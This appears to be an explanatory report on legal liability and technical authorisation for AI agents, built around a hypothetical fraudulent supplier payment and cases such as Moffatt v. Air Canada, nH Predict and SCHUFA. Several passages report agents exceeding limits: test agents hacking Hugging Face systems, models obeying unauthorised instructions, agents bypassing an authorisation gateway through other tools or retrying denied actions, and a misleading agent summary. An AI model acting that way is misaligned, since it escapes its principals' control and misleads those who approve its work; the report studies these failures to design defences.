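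OpenAI's *Business Terms* make the customer "solely responsible" for all use of the outputs and for judging whether they are accurate and suitable. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, the customer is responsible for all activity under its account and acknowledges that factual statements in the outputs may be false and need independent checking. Similar clauses also apply to individuals, as on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Meta acquired. Meta changed Moltbook's terms in March 2026, and according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*, human users became solely responsible for what their agents do and fail to do.

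Meta announced new Commercial Terms for the autumn of 2026 that would have covered any business use of its products, even running a Facebook page. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes a passage stating that AI features "may make mistakes" and that customers are "solely responsible" for them and accept all the risks. Businesses would have accepted the terms without signing anything, simply by using the products after the start date, and those that disagreed would have had to stop. Meta paused the terms in early November, before they took effect, after journalists and two US senators had objected, mainly to another clause that let Meta crawl business websites.

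Search Engine Journal's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* compares the paused clause with Meta's existing terms for AI-generated advertisements, which stay in force. Under the existing terms, advertisers who use or publish generated content are solely responsible for judging whether it is correct and fit for the public. The paused clause would have made them responsible for everything the AI features produced or changed, including features that Meta had switched on automatically. This is harder to defend than holding advertisers responsible for content they chose to use, because Meta would have passed the risk of features it controlled to advertisers who might not have known they were on. Meta answered that advertisers can switch off individual features at any time.

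Clauses of this kind stop the customer from recovering its own losses from the provider. If the terms include an indemnity, the customer must also repay the provider for claims that other people bring. Meta's terms for its AI business agents, which were not among the documents it paused, contain an indemnity that covers lawyers' fees. National Law Review gives the example of an agent that misstates a company's refund policy to a shopper on WhatsApp. The company may face the shopper's claim and also have to pay for Meta's defence if the shopper sues Meta.

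Courts can refuse to enforce contract terms that divide responsibility. They may do so because the customer never agreed to the terms. *I Almost Told The Reporter There Was Nothing Here* (Legal 500, 2026), a lawyer's article, points to a 2007 case in which the phone company Talk America posted new terms on its website without telling its customers. A US federal appeals court held that the new terms were only an offer, which a customer who did not know of them could not have accepted. Courts may also refuse because a term is unfair. In the UK, a business that excludes liability for breach of contract in its standard terms often has to show that the exclusion is reasonable, and no business can exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

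### Outsiders and the Air Canada chatbot

These terms cannot take away an injured outsider's claim, because the outsider never agreed to them. They only affect which company ends up paying it, and even then only if the company that gave the indemnity has the money.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a customer's claim over wrong information from an airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026), the chatbot answered that a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Moffatt did so, but the airline refused because its policy, stated on another page of the same website, allowed no applications after the journey.

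Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a "remarkable submission". It ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's information accurate, and that a customer had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

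The decision binds no other court and the sum was small, but lawyers expect other courts to follow it because it applies ordinary law to a new kind of web page. The tribunal did not need to ask who had built the chatbot or what the airline had agreed with its supplier. Moffatt's case would have been just as strong if their contract had made Air Canada solely responsible.

Many purchases involve more than one such contract. FBT Gibbons' *What Epic Reveals About Agentic Commerce* describes a merchant that sells through Shopify, takes payment through Stripe, uses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and reaches buyers through Apple or Google. Each company has its own terms, which may conflict with the others'. The outcome of a dispute then depends on which contract governs the step that failed.

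### Whether an AI agent is an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent's acts within its authority bind the principal, and the agent owes the principal duties of loyalty and care. An agent who exceeds that authority may have to pay for the consequences personally. This safeguard does not apply to AI agents, which have no money and no legal personality.

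US law mostly treats software as a tool. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm article, cites the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, under which a computer program is an instrument of the person using it. A company therefore cannot argue that its software acted outside the scope of its job, as employers sometimes argue about an employee. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, software can make a binding contract for its user even if no human reviewed the deal. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to the law firm Proskauer.

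A customer might still argue that the company behind the software is its legal agent. According to Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, if a provider runs a shopping agent for its customers, a court could find that the provider acts as the customer's agent and owes the customer loyalty. The court would consider how the customer set up the software and the terms the customer accepted. However, Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, found that commercial AI providers generally do not contract as fiduciary agents, meaning agents bound to put the customer's interests first. Being treated as an agent can also expose a provider to claims from people who aren't its customers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, cited by Dickinson Wright, a federal court in California allowed a rejected job applicant to proceed with a claim that a company selling hiring software had acted as the employers'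 agent and was therefore liable for discrimination.

Treating software as a tool is simple and gives outsiders an obvious defendant. It fits less well when the law requires intent and the software does something its user neither asked for nor could have prevented.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Laws that require intent can be hard to apply to AI agents, and hacking is the clearest example. The main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody at OpenAI had meant them to. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that a former Federal Trade Commission official said at a congressional panel that existing law on negligence, defective products and unfair business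 practices still applied. "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," he said. Other speakers warned that a developer does not acquire criminal intent just because its agent commits an unlawful act.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make operators (roughly, deployers) liable under the anti-hacking statute if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers (roughly, providers) would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop an operator or developer.

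An operator's liability depends heavily on whether the law tests the operator's recklessness or the agent's. A program has no state of mind in law, so a court would find it hard to decide whether the agent was reckless. Hawley had earlier described the idea differently. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes an op-ed in which he wrote that users should be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". On that reading, a court would examine what the operator knew about the agent, what access the operator gave it and whether the operator watched what happened, all of which a court can judge by ordinary standards.

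The bill would affect providers that rely on "solely responsible" clauses, because a contract can shift the cost of a civil claim to a customer but cannot transfer the provider's own criminal liability. The bill was still a proposal in November 2026, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more regulation of AI. It also covers only hacking, which the agent that paid the fraudster did not do.

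### Who would bear Okafor's loss

The supplier, the outsider in Okafor's case, has the simplest position. It delivered the goods and has not been paid. A payment to someone else does not normally settle a debt, so the firm still owes the supplier €48,000, whatever part the agent played in the mistake. The answer may change if the fraudster sent the new bank details from the supplier's own hacked mailbox. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a car dealer had paid about $736,000 to a hacker posing as the seller. A US appeals court sent the case back for a trial on which company had been better placed to prevent the fraud, which is close to Calabresi's question about the cheapest precaution.

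The firm would next turn to its bank, which would probably answer that the firm authorised the transfer. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and warn the customer of any mismatch before the customer authorises the payment. A bank that failed to check may have to refund the money. If the bank sent a warning and the harness ignored it, the firm bears the loss. The American rules on unauthorised transfers, Regulation E, protect only consumers, and even a consumer would have trouble using them to recover money lost through an agent's mistake. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) points out that consumers have to show that they received no benefit from the payment, which is difficult if an agent bought something they did not want and it arrived.

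The agent's provider is the other party that could afford to cover the loss. Under terms like those of OpenAI or Anthropic, the firm was responsible for checking the agent's output, and it is unlikely to recover anything unless it negotiated a better contract or persuades a court to set aside the provider's exclusion of liability. The Product Liability Directive gives neither the firm nor the supplier a claim, because both are businesses and the loss is purely financial. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to an agent that pays invoices. A firm that relied on these laws alone would bear the whole €48,000 loss.

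A payments law modelled on the Automated Vehicles Act would have divided the loss differently. Somebody would have had to specify in advance which payments the agent could make alone, and a company with sufficient funds would have been responsible for the agent's choice of account. Okafor, like a user-in-charge, would have been immune for a choice that the window did not show, but still responsible for the amount. No legislature has proposed such a law, and for ordinary invoices the cost of authorising each agent might well exceed the fraud it prevented.

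Okafor is unlikely to have to pay the firm back, though it is possible under English law. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver had run over his father at work. The House of Lords held that the employer, in fact its insurers, could recover the compensation from the driver. The decision was so unpopular that insurers agreed not to use it except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. The firm can still discipline Okafor or refuse a promotion without going to court, as long as it has a version of events in which the finance manager chose the account.

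## Authorising each action before it happens

The firm can blame Okafor partly because nothing connects its general rules to this particular payment. PAY-3 covers every payment over €10,000 and the provider's terms cover everything the agent does, but the dispute is about €48,000 sent to one account on one day. A grant issued beforehand for that one payment makes the connection. The process for a supplier's invoice has five steps.

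1. The agent proposes the payment in full, with the supplier, the invoice, the amount and the account.
2. A component that the agent cannot alter checks the proposal against a specific version of the payment rule.
3. If the proposal passes, the component issues a grant for exactly those details. Where the rule calls for a person's approval, it asks that person first.
4. The payment tool compares the grant with the payment it is about to make, and refuses if they differ.
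5. The component and the payment tool each record the outcome.

The check sits outside the agent because models are unreliable at enforcing limits on themselves. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) ran 15 language models through eight attack scenarios in which someone without authority tried to get an agent to act. Some models refused every attack, one refused only 38 per cent, and the most expensive refused half. Kodathala then put a gateway on a separate machine, where the agent could neither read nor change the rules, and no attack succeeded with any model. In a set of simulated banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven calls that attackers had induced, but it also blocked one legitimate first-time payment. These results come from the gateway's own developer.

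### The execution boundary

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the execution boundary as the last point at which a system can still refuse a proposed action before it has an effect outside the system. For the payment, this point comes after the agent finishes its request and before the instruction goes to the bank. Once the instruction is sent, the firm can only ask for the money back. A check on the agent's earlier plan, such as "pay this week's invoices", would come too early because the plan contains no account number.

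Their paper is a conformance profile, a list of requirements that a system must meet to claim that it handles this point properly. The profile writes the decision as a function:

`Γ_K(P, I, x, Ev, Ctx, t) → (d, r, π)`

Here x is the proposed action with every detail filled in, and I is a trusted statement of what the user asked for. K is the root policy and P is the operational policy, each a set of rules. Ev is the evidence, Ctx the surrounding circumstances and t the time. The function returns a decision d, a reason code r and a derivation π, which is a step-by-step justification that another program can check.

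The operational policy can add requirements but cannot remove, weaken or rename those in the root policy. If PAY-3 were the root policy, the accounts department could add a phone call to the supplier but could not drop the named approver during a busy month. The function can allow an action only if every required piece of evidence counts as valid, which excludes evidence that is missing, expired, unknown or contradicted by other evidence.

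A decision to allow the payment does not itself move any money. The system stores the decision and everything it rested on in one record, and issues the grant separately, so an auditor can hold the record without being able to pay anyone with it. A grant works once. It cannot become valid again after someone uses or revokes it, or after it expires. To test this, Wu and colleagues had 32 processes try to use the same grant at the same moment. In each of 100 trials, exactly one attempt succeeded. Wu and colleagues work for a security company, and they tested a small prototype that held its grants in memory. They do not claim that it is ready for real payments.

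### When an approval goes stale

A grant can match its action exactly and still rest on facts that have changed. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. It approves a claim for $4,800, but before the money goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but it no longer justifies the payment.

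One approach separates the approval, which is a recorded decision, from the allowance, which is the current permission to act on it and serves as a grant. The controller, a program that sits between the agent and the payment system, records every fact, rule version and authority used in the decision. If any of these later changes, the decision record becomes stale and the controller has to decide again, but unrelated events have no effect.

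The record stays stale permanently, even if the changed fact returns to its old value, because the log keeps the intervening change. Suppose Okafor had approved the payment to the supplier's usual account, and someone had then switched the account and switched it back. Every value would match the approval again, but a finance department would want to know about the switch before paying. The controller makes a final check immediately before payment, and the system must not allow any new event between the check and the payment.

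Bhadane and colleagues, some of whom work for a company in this business, tested the design on 42 cases that they wrote themselves. In 15 of them, an approval later became invalid. The controller held 14 of these actions in time. In the other case, the facts changed after a valid dispatch, so the effect had to be compensated. The comparison system never rechecked anything and missed all 15. That comparison favours the design, and they acknowledge that an ordinary check of the current rules at the time of payment could catch many of the same changes. The controller also required more human attention, sending 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with 5 for the other system.

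Whether an approval survives a change to the case depends on which facts count as relevant. When the researchers treated every change as relevant, five test cases full of irrelevant events produced 74 fresh decisions and five needless cancellations. When they used a declared list of relevant facts, the same cases produced neither. But a list can be incomplete. If the firm had left out the supplier's bank details, the only relevant fact that changed, an approval would have remained valid after the change.

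### Why a click is not a grant

Okafor clicked in the agent's own chat window, and the harness recorded the click. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this situation. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, and its authors work for companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version on AI identity management. Zhao reports that the new version keeps the rule that local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

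The draft builds on OAuth, a standard that lets people give one application limited access to an account held with another. The agent's request can trigger a notification on the user's phone, where the user approves or refuses without giving the agent a password. If the user approves, an authorisation server separate from the agent issues a token, a credential that the receiving service can verify. The model must never have access to these credentials, since someone could trick it into revealing them. A click in a chat window may start this process but cannot replace it.

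The draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty. According to the draft, confirmations in the middle of a task may need more design work, a gap that matters for Okafor.

A verified token can still be too broad. Ordinary access tokens often cover many transactions, so a thief who found one in a log file could use it to send a larger sum. The draft recommends transaction tokens for the chain of services that handles a request internally. Each is tied to one transaction and fails if anyone changes details such as the amount. However, Zhao points out that the minimum audit record in the working group's version requires the action requested, but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. A firm could meet that minimum and still be unable to show which account someone approved.

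Zhao gives an example of better records, in which three separately written logs match on the details that matter. An agent emails a document at 10:02 on 4 March. The agent's log lists a grant, and the authorisation server's log shows that a signed-in user had approved that grant for the same recipient and file. The mail gateway, which other staff run, logs the delivery with a matching fingerprint of the attachment.

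Zhao also proves that approval without such details cannot support a claim that people approved the actions. The proof compares two possible versions of Okafor's case. In one, the finance manager looked up the account and approved it. In the other, nobody did. The harness records the same click in both, and no independent record mentions the account. An auditor who receives identical records must reach the same verdict in both versions, so "a person approved the account" would be wrong in one of them. Under what Zhao calls the authorisation condition, the evidence must show that a person approved the particular details the policy requires. Separate conditions cover whether the records include every action.

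### What Okafor confirmed

The PAY-3 rule already required the right details, but nothing in the harness enforced it. The click, the rule and a usable grant compare as follows.

| Detail | Okafor's click | PAY-3, version 2 | A valid grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | Someone using Okafor's account | A named person | Okafor, signed in to the authorisation server |
| Amount | €48,000 | Must be stated | €48,000 |
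| Account | Not shown | Must be stated | The full number, marked as changed that morning |
| Time | Before the transfer | Before the transfer | Before the transfer, with an expiry time and for one use |
| Check on the new account | None | Not required | Who phoned the supplier, and when |
| Rule in force | Not shown | Not applicable | PAY-3, version 2 |

The payment broke PAY-3 regardless of who was to blame, because no approval stated the account. Enforcing the rule would have stopped the harness from paying on that click.

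They might not have stopped the fraud. If the agent had shown Okafor the new account number, Okafor could well have approved it, since few people know a supplier's account number by heart. That is why the last two rows go beyond PAY-3. Under a scheme like Wu and colleagues', the firm could require a record of a phone call after any change of bank details, and no grant would be issued without it. The profile does not establish that the evidence is true, so a clerk who invented the call could still get the payment through.

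A grant of this kind would also divide responsibility for a single payment in the way proposed earlier. It would name Okafor as responsible for the amount and whoever phoned the supplier as responsible for the account. If the firm later claimed that Okafor had chosen the account, the grant would be evidence against that claim.

### When one agent passes work to another

Suppose the firm uses two agents, one that reads invoices and another that pays them. The invoice agent sends the payment agent a message that Okafor has approved €48,000. If the payment agent relies on the text alone, an attacker who can influence the invoice agent can invent an approval.

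According to Zhao, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents need authenticated delegation, so that others can verify who authorised an agent to act. In Kasselman and colleagues' draft, the token can identify both the agent and the person it acts for, and an agent can present a token when it calls another agent. If the other service uses a different authorisation server, as an outside bank would, the agent exchanges its token for one that server accepts. The payment agent could then check the identities and the grant for itself. Similarly, in Kodathala's gateway, a message that claims an owner's approval has no effect without the owner's cryptographic signature.

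An agent should not be able to pass on more authority than it has. Wu and colleagues note that systems based on capabilities, which are protected tokens that carry specific rights, let a holder pass on a token with narrower rights. The invoice agent could pass on the right to pay this invoice to this account, but not a general right to pay suppliers.

*Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, adds a link back to the user. The user confirms a proposed permission, and later services can use the resulting token to check the permission's limits and where the original instruction came from, without seeing the user's exact words. Another individual draft, *AI Agent Authorization* (2026), leaves chains of agents to a companion document. Verified identities show how authority passed down the chain, but Zhao leaves open how to divide responsibility along it. If the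 invoice agent misread the account and the payment agent made the payment with a valid token, the chain would show who passed on the wrong number, but the firm and its software suppliers would still have to argue about who was at fault.

### Paths around the check

A grant protects only the actions that need one. When Kodathala connected the gateway to two existing agent systems and left their own tools for files, commands and web access switched on, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action. The rules were not at fault, because the model never consulted the gateway. Preventing this requires disabling the extra tools and keeping the credentials where only the gateway can use them. In the firm's case, if the agent's machine held a second banking login, the agent could use it to act without a grant.

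*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, notes that agents by design try other paths after someone denies a request. Participants also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked.

Separate grants can also add up to something nobody would have approved. Five transfers of €9,600 total €48,000, but each is below the €10,000 threshold at which PAY-3 requires a person's approval. Kodathala acknowledges this weakness in checks that judge one call at a time. A weekly limit on the total paid to one account would catch the five transfers, because each check would count earlier payments.

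### Approval by habit

Another limit is that people often approve actions that go beyond the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the task required, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Each request described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. People who had to decide on every action approved 40 per cent of the excessive ones. Almost all of them approved one of these, a phone call to the airport that many users might welcome. They approved about a third of the other six.

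Asking for approval less often did not help. A second group saw requests only for the ten actions that a model had flagged, and approved 46 per cent of the excessive ones. A third group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The two-thirds figure is harder to compare because these participants were asked only about actions under their own "ask" rules.

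Yan's participants spent about eleven minutes on the task and had no money of their own at stake. The experiment shows how readily people approve what they did not ask for. It does not isolate habit or fatigue as the cause, though evidence from working life points to them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users switch on to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, for instance by showing a command that ran a script but not what the script would do. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described giving up on reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. A record of a hundred earlier approvals by Okafor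 would therefore be poor evidence that Okafor trusted the agent.

Better records of what people saw would help, but they would not show what people understood. In another of Bhadane and colleagues' examples, an agent reduces three exceptions in an insurance application to "one material issue", and a junior underwriter approves on the basis of that summary. Their system keeps the three exceptions alongside the summary, so a reviewer can later see that the summary was misleading. No grant records how the underwriter interpreted the summary. A grant can show that the account number was on Okafor's screen, but not that Okafor read it or understood that a new number might mean fraud.

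### One payment at a time or a defined batch

Approving each action separately shows a person every detail, but it also produces so many requests that people stop reading them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that make fewer requests, either by asking once about a whole plan or by interrupting only when an action crosses a set boundary. Some coding tools also let a user extend an approval to the rest of a session. A plan may not yet include the account, and a session-wide permission doesn't specify any payment, so the payment tool can't rely on either for details to compare.

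Zhao's example policy lets a person approve several documents for one recipient in a single grant that lists each document. Zhao argues that such a batch stays checkable, while approving items one by one may encourage people to accept whatever the system proposes. For the firm, a batch grant would list each supplier, amount and account. Each payment would have to match its line, and a change to one account should cancel only that line.

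One bad entry is easier to miss in a batch of 50 than on its own screen. Yan's experiment did not include a batch, so it cannot show whether people would catch more or fewer bad entries that way. It makes sense to separate payments by risk. If 50 invoices are due on Friday and one supplier has changed its bank details, Okafor could approve the 49 ordinary payments as a list and deal with the fiftieth alone, after someone has phoned the supplier. First payments to new suppliers and unusually large sums should also be handled individually. This catches a change made on the day of payment, but if a fraudster altered the account a month earlier, the payment would appear on the ordinary list unless the firm also checked every change when it was made.

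## How a past decision is given a new meaning

A grant can establish what someone approved before the money left, but people can still redescribe the payment afterwards in five ways. The firm in Okafor's case used two of them when it judged the payment under a later rule and said that the agent "only recommended" it. The other three examples in the table are variations on the case.

| What changes | In the payment | Can a tamper-evident log expose it? |
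|---|---|---|
| An entry | Someone edits Okafor's confirmation so that it lists the new account number | Yes, if an outsider holds a fingerprint of the log from before the edit |
| What the log leaves out | The log has no entry for the change of bank details that morning | Only if someone deleted the entry after the harness wrote it |
| The rule | The firm judges the payment under version 3 of PAY-3 | Only if the log shows which version was in force |
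| The system's role | The firm says that the agent "only recommended" the payment | No |
| The reasons | A manager explains that the payment was urgent because the supplier had threatened to stop deliveries | No, though a reader can see that no earlier entry mentions a threat |

Deleting an entry is detectable because the remaining entries no longer match the old fingerprint, but this check can't detect events that nobody recorded, such as the tool calls missing from SWE-agent's files.

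A rule change is easy to expose if the log stores the rule's text, or a fingerprint of it, with each decision. The firm could still argue that version 3 only spells out what version 2 always meant, but anyone with both texts can judge that argument.

A new role is harder to catch because nothing in the entries contradicts it. A confirmation followed by a call to the payment tool is equally consistent with Okafor deciding and the agent obeying, and with the agent deciding and Okafor approving the payment without scrutiny. New reasons are also hard to catch, since the supplier may really have made a threat that nobody wrote down. Storing the agent's stated reason has limited value, because a model's explanation may not match the process that produced its output.

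### Hindsight and outcome bias

Honest people also reinterpret decisions, usually without noticing. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read short passages about little-known events, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group was not told how the war ended. Four other groups were each told that a different outcome had occurred, so most of them had false information. People who were not told the ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent, while those told the British had won gave it 57 per cent. For a stalemate that ended in a peace settlement, the figure rose from 12 to 27 per cent.

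In a second experiment, Fischhoff told people the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates were still too high. In a third, people overestimated what other students who had not learned the outcome would have predicted. Chen, Feldman and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with nearly 900 people and found the same bias. A reviewer who promises to disregard the outcome is therefore unlikely to succeed.

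Hindsight makes an outcome look more predictable than it was. A related error, outcome bias, makes a decision look worse because it turned out badly. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. Participants rated the decision on a seven-point scale, sometimes reading that the operation had succeeded and sometimes that the man had died. They rated the same decision higher when he survived, even though they had all the information the doctor had. Participants who were asked whether outcomes should affect such ratings said they should not.

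The first of these experiments had only 20 participants, all students, and each saw both versions. Aiyer, Feldman and colleagues (2023) repeated it online with nearly 700 people, showing each only one version, and found a larger effect, about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

The same tendency affects judgments of negligence. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge in winter, when debris might jam against it and cause a flood. Of those who judged before any flood, 24 per cent favoured the precaution, while 57 per cent of those told that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking it.

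Okafor had no strong reason to suspect the changed bank details, although they look like an obvious warning to colleagues after the fraud. In the invented figures used earlier, one payment in 50 follows a change of details and one in 2,000 is fraudulent, so 39 out of 40 changes are innocent. The firm can still be faulted without hindsight, because an average of €1,200 is at stake each time a supplier's account changes and a phone call to check costs about €15. A reviewer who works through such numbers from records made before the loss is more likely to judge fairly than one who tries to forget the loss.

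Outcomes are sometimes relevant, however. Baron and Hershey's participants knew everything the doctor knew, which is rare in practice. When a reviewer knows little about how someone decided, a bad result is some evidence that the person overlooked something and a good reason to examine the records.

### nH Predict

An American health-insurance case has produced a detailed dispute over whether a tool made decisions or only advised. The tool, nH Predict, from UnitedHealth Group's company naviHealth, compares a patient with a database of about six million others to estimate, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of insurers, describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022.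 UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year more, until he died.

In *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023), his estate and another family alleged that UnitedHealth used AI "in place of real medical professionals" to deny care. They also alleged an error rate of 90 per cent. HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that this is the share of challenged denials that were later reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. In 100,000 denials, that would mean about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so nobody can apply the 90 per cent to the other 99,800 denials. Denials that patients didn't appeal may still have been wrong.

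UnitedHealth gives a different account in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It calls nH Predict a "care support tool" that helps staff plan for a patient's discharge. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses, physical therapists and similar staff, can approve care but not deny it. If they are unsure, they refer the case to one of about 122 doctors who serve as medical directors. According to UnitedHealth, only these doctors deny coverage, and they apply Medicare's criteria without relying on the tool.

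The same filing acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient should stay. A review can lead to a denial, so a tool that influences the review date may influence when care ends. HEALTH CARE un-covered also reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, the projection could have largely determined when patients left, even if a doctor signed every denial.

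Most of the families' claims failed because federal Medicare law overrides them. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about their care. The documents work as a responsibility boundary because they set out the division between people and software before anyone's care was at issue. The families don't have to prove that the tool was inaccurate, only that it did a job the company had promised people would do.

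In a March order in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to produce documents going back to January 2017. The company had objected that it did not use the nH Predict tool until July 2019. The court answered that changes in training, incentives and denials around that date could be evidence of what the tool did. It cited a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That finding alone does not show how much of the increase came from the software rather than from naviHealth's staff and policies, which arrived at the same time.

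The order covers documents on whether naviHealth designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions, but not the tool's source code or data. The court did not decide whether nH Predict made coverage decisions, because that is the question for the main proceedings.

The families also contend, in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), that members paid too much for their insurance because nH Predict replaced the claims review they had been promised. On 1 September 2026, the court allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over prices filed with a regulator (*Minute Entry for proceedings held before Magistrate Judge Shannon G. Elkins*, 2026). The court also extended the deadline for the families' experts to 14 October from 14 September, the date set in its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling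 Order* (2026), and told both sides to submit a joint proposal on extending the other deadlines.

Nobody has yet established that UnitedHealth changed its description of nH Predict after the complaints. The company may have called it a support tool from the start, in which case the dispute is over whether that description was ever true.

Organisations can also redescribe a tool in the opposite direction, by saying that the algorithm made the decision. Killoran and Park (2026) warn in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that institutions may deflect blame this way. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot came close to this. An organisation can point to a human signature if it calls its software an adviser, or excuse its staff if it calls the software the decider. Which description helps it more depends on what it is accused of, which is a good reason to write the description down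 beforehand.

### SCHUFA

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) resolved a similar dispute by asking what happened to people with low credit scores. A lender had refused credit to a woman identified in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and said that it only supplied information to its customers, who made the decisions. OQ complained to the data-protection authority of the state of Hesse, and went to court after it took no further action.

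*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, used computers to produce a credit score automatically, but a lender refused the loan. The court had to decide whether the score or the refusal was the decision.

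The CJEU held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, traces this to the referring German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The other argument was that counting only the lender's refusal would leave a gap in protection. Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* explains that OQ could not then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision. The lender would have owed her an explanation but would generally not have had the information to give one.

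The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so a lender that overrules a third of low scores might or might not count as relying strongly on them. It concerns rights over personal data and does not settle who pays for a wrongful refusal. The CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception for credit scoring, as the law firm Michalsons notes.

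The reasoning is useful beyond credit because it depends on how often the people who received the output departed from it, not on what anybody called the score. In the case of Okafor's payment, nobody could have departed from the agent's choice of account, because nobody saw it. For nH Predict, the best evidence would be how often doctors extended cover past the projected date and how often cover ended on or near it.

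### Role drift

Sometimes the original description was accurate when the organisation approved the system but later became false. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach describes how a tool can keep its approval, documents and place on the risk register while its function changes. A provider may update the model, or staff may connect it to other software or come to rely on it. In one of her examples, a tool adopted to summarise documents ends up ranking or screening them, which carries different legal risks. In another, staff defer to a decision-support tool until its output becomes, in practice, the decision.

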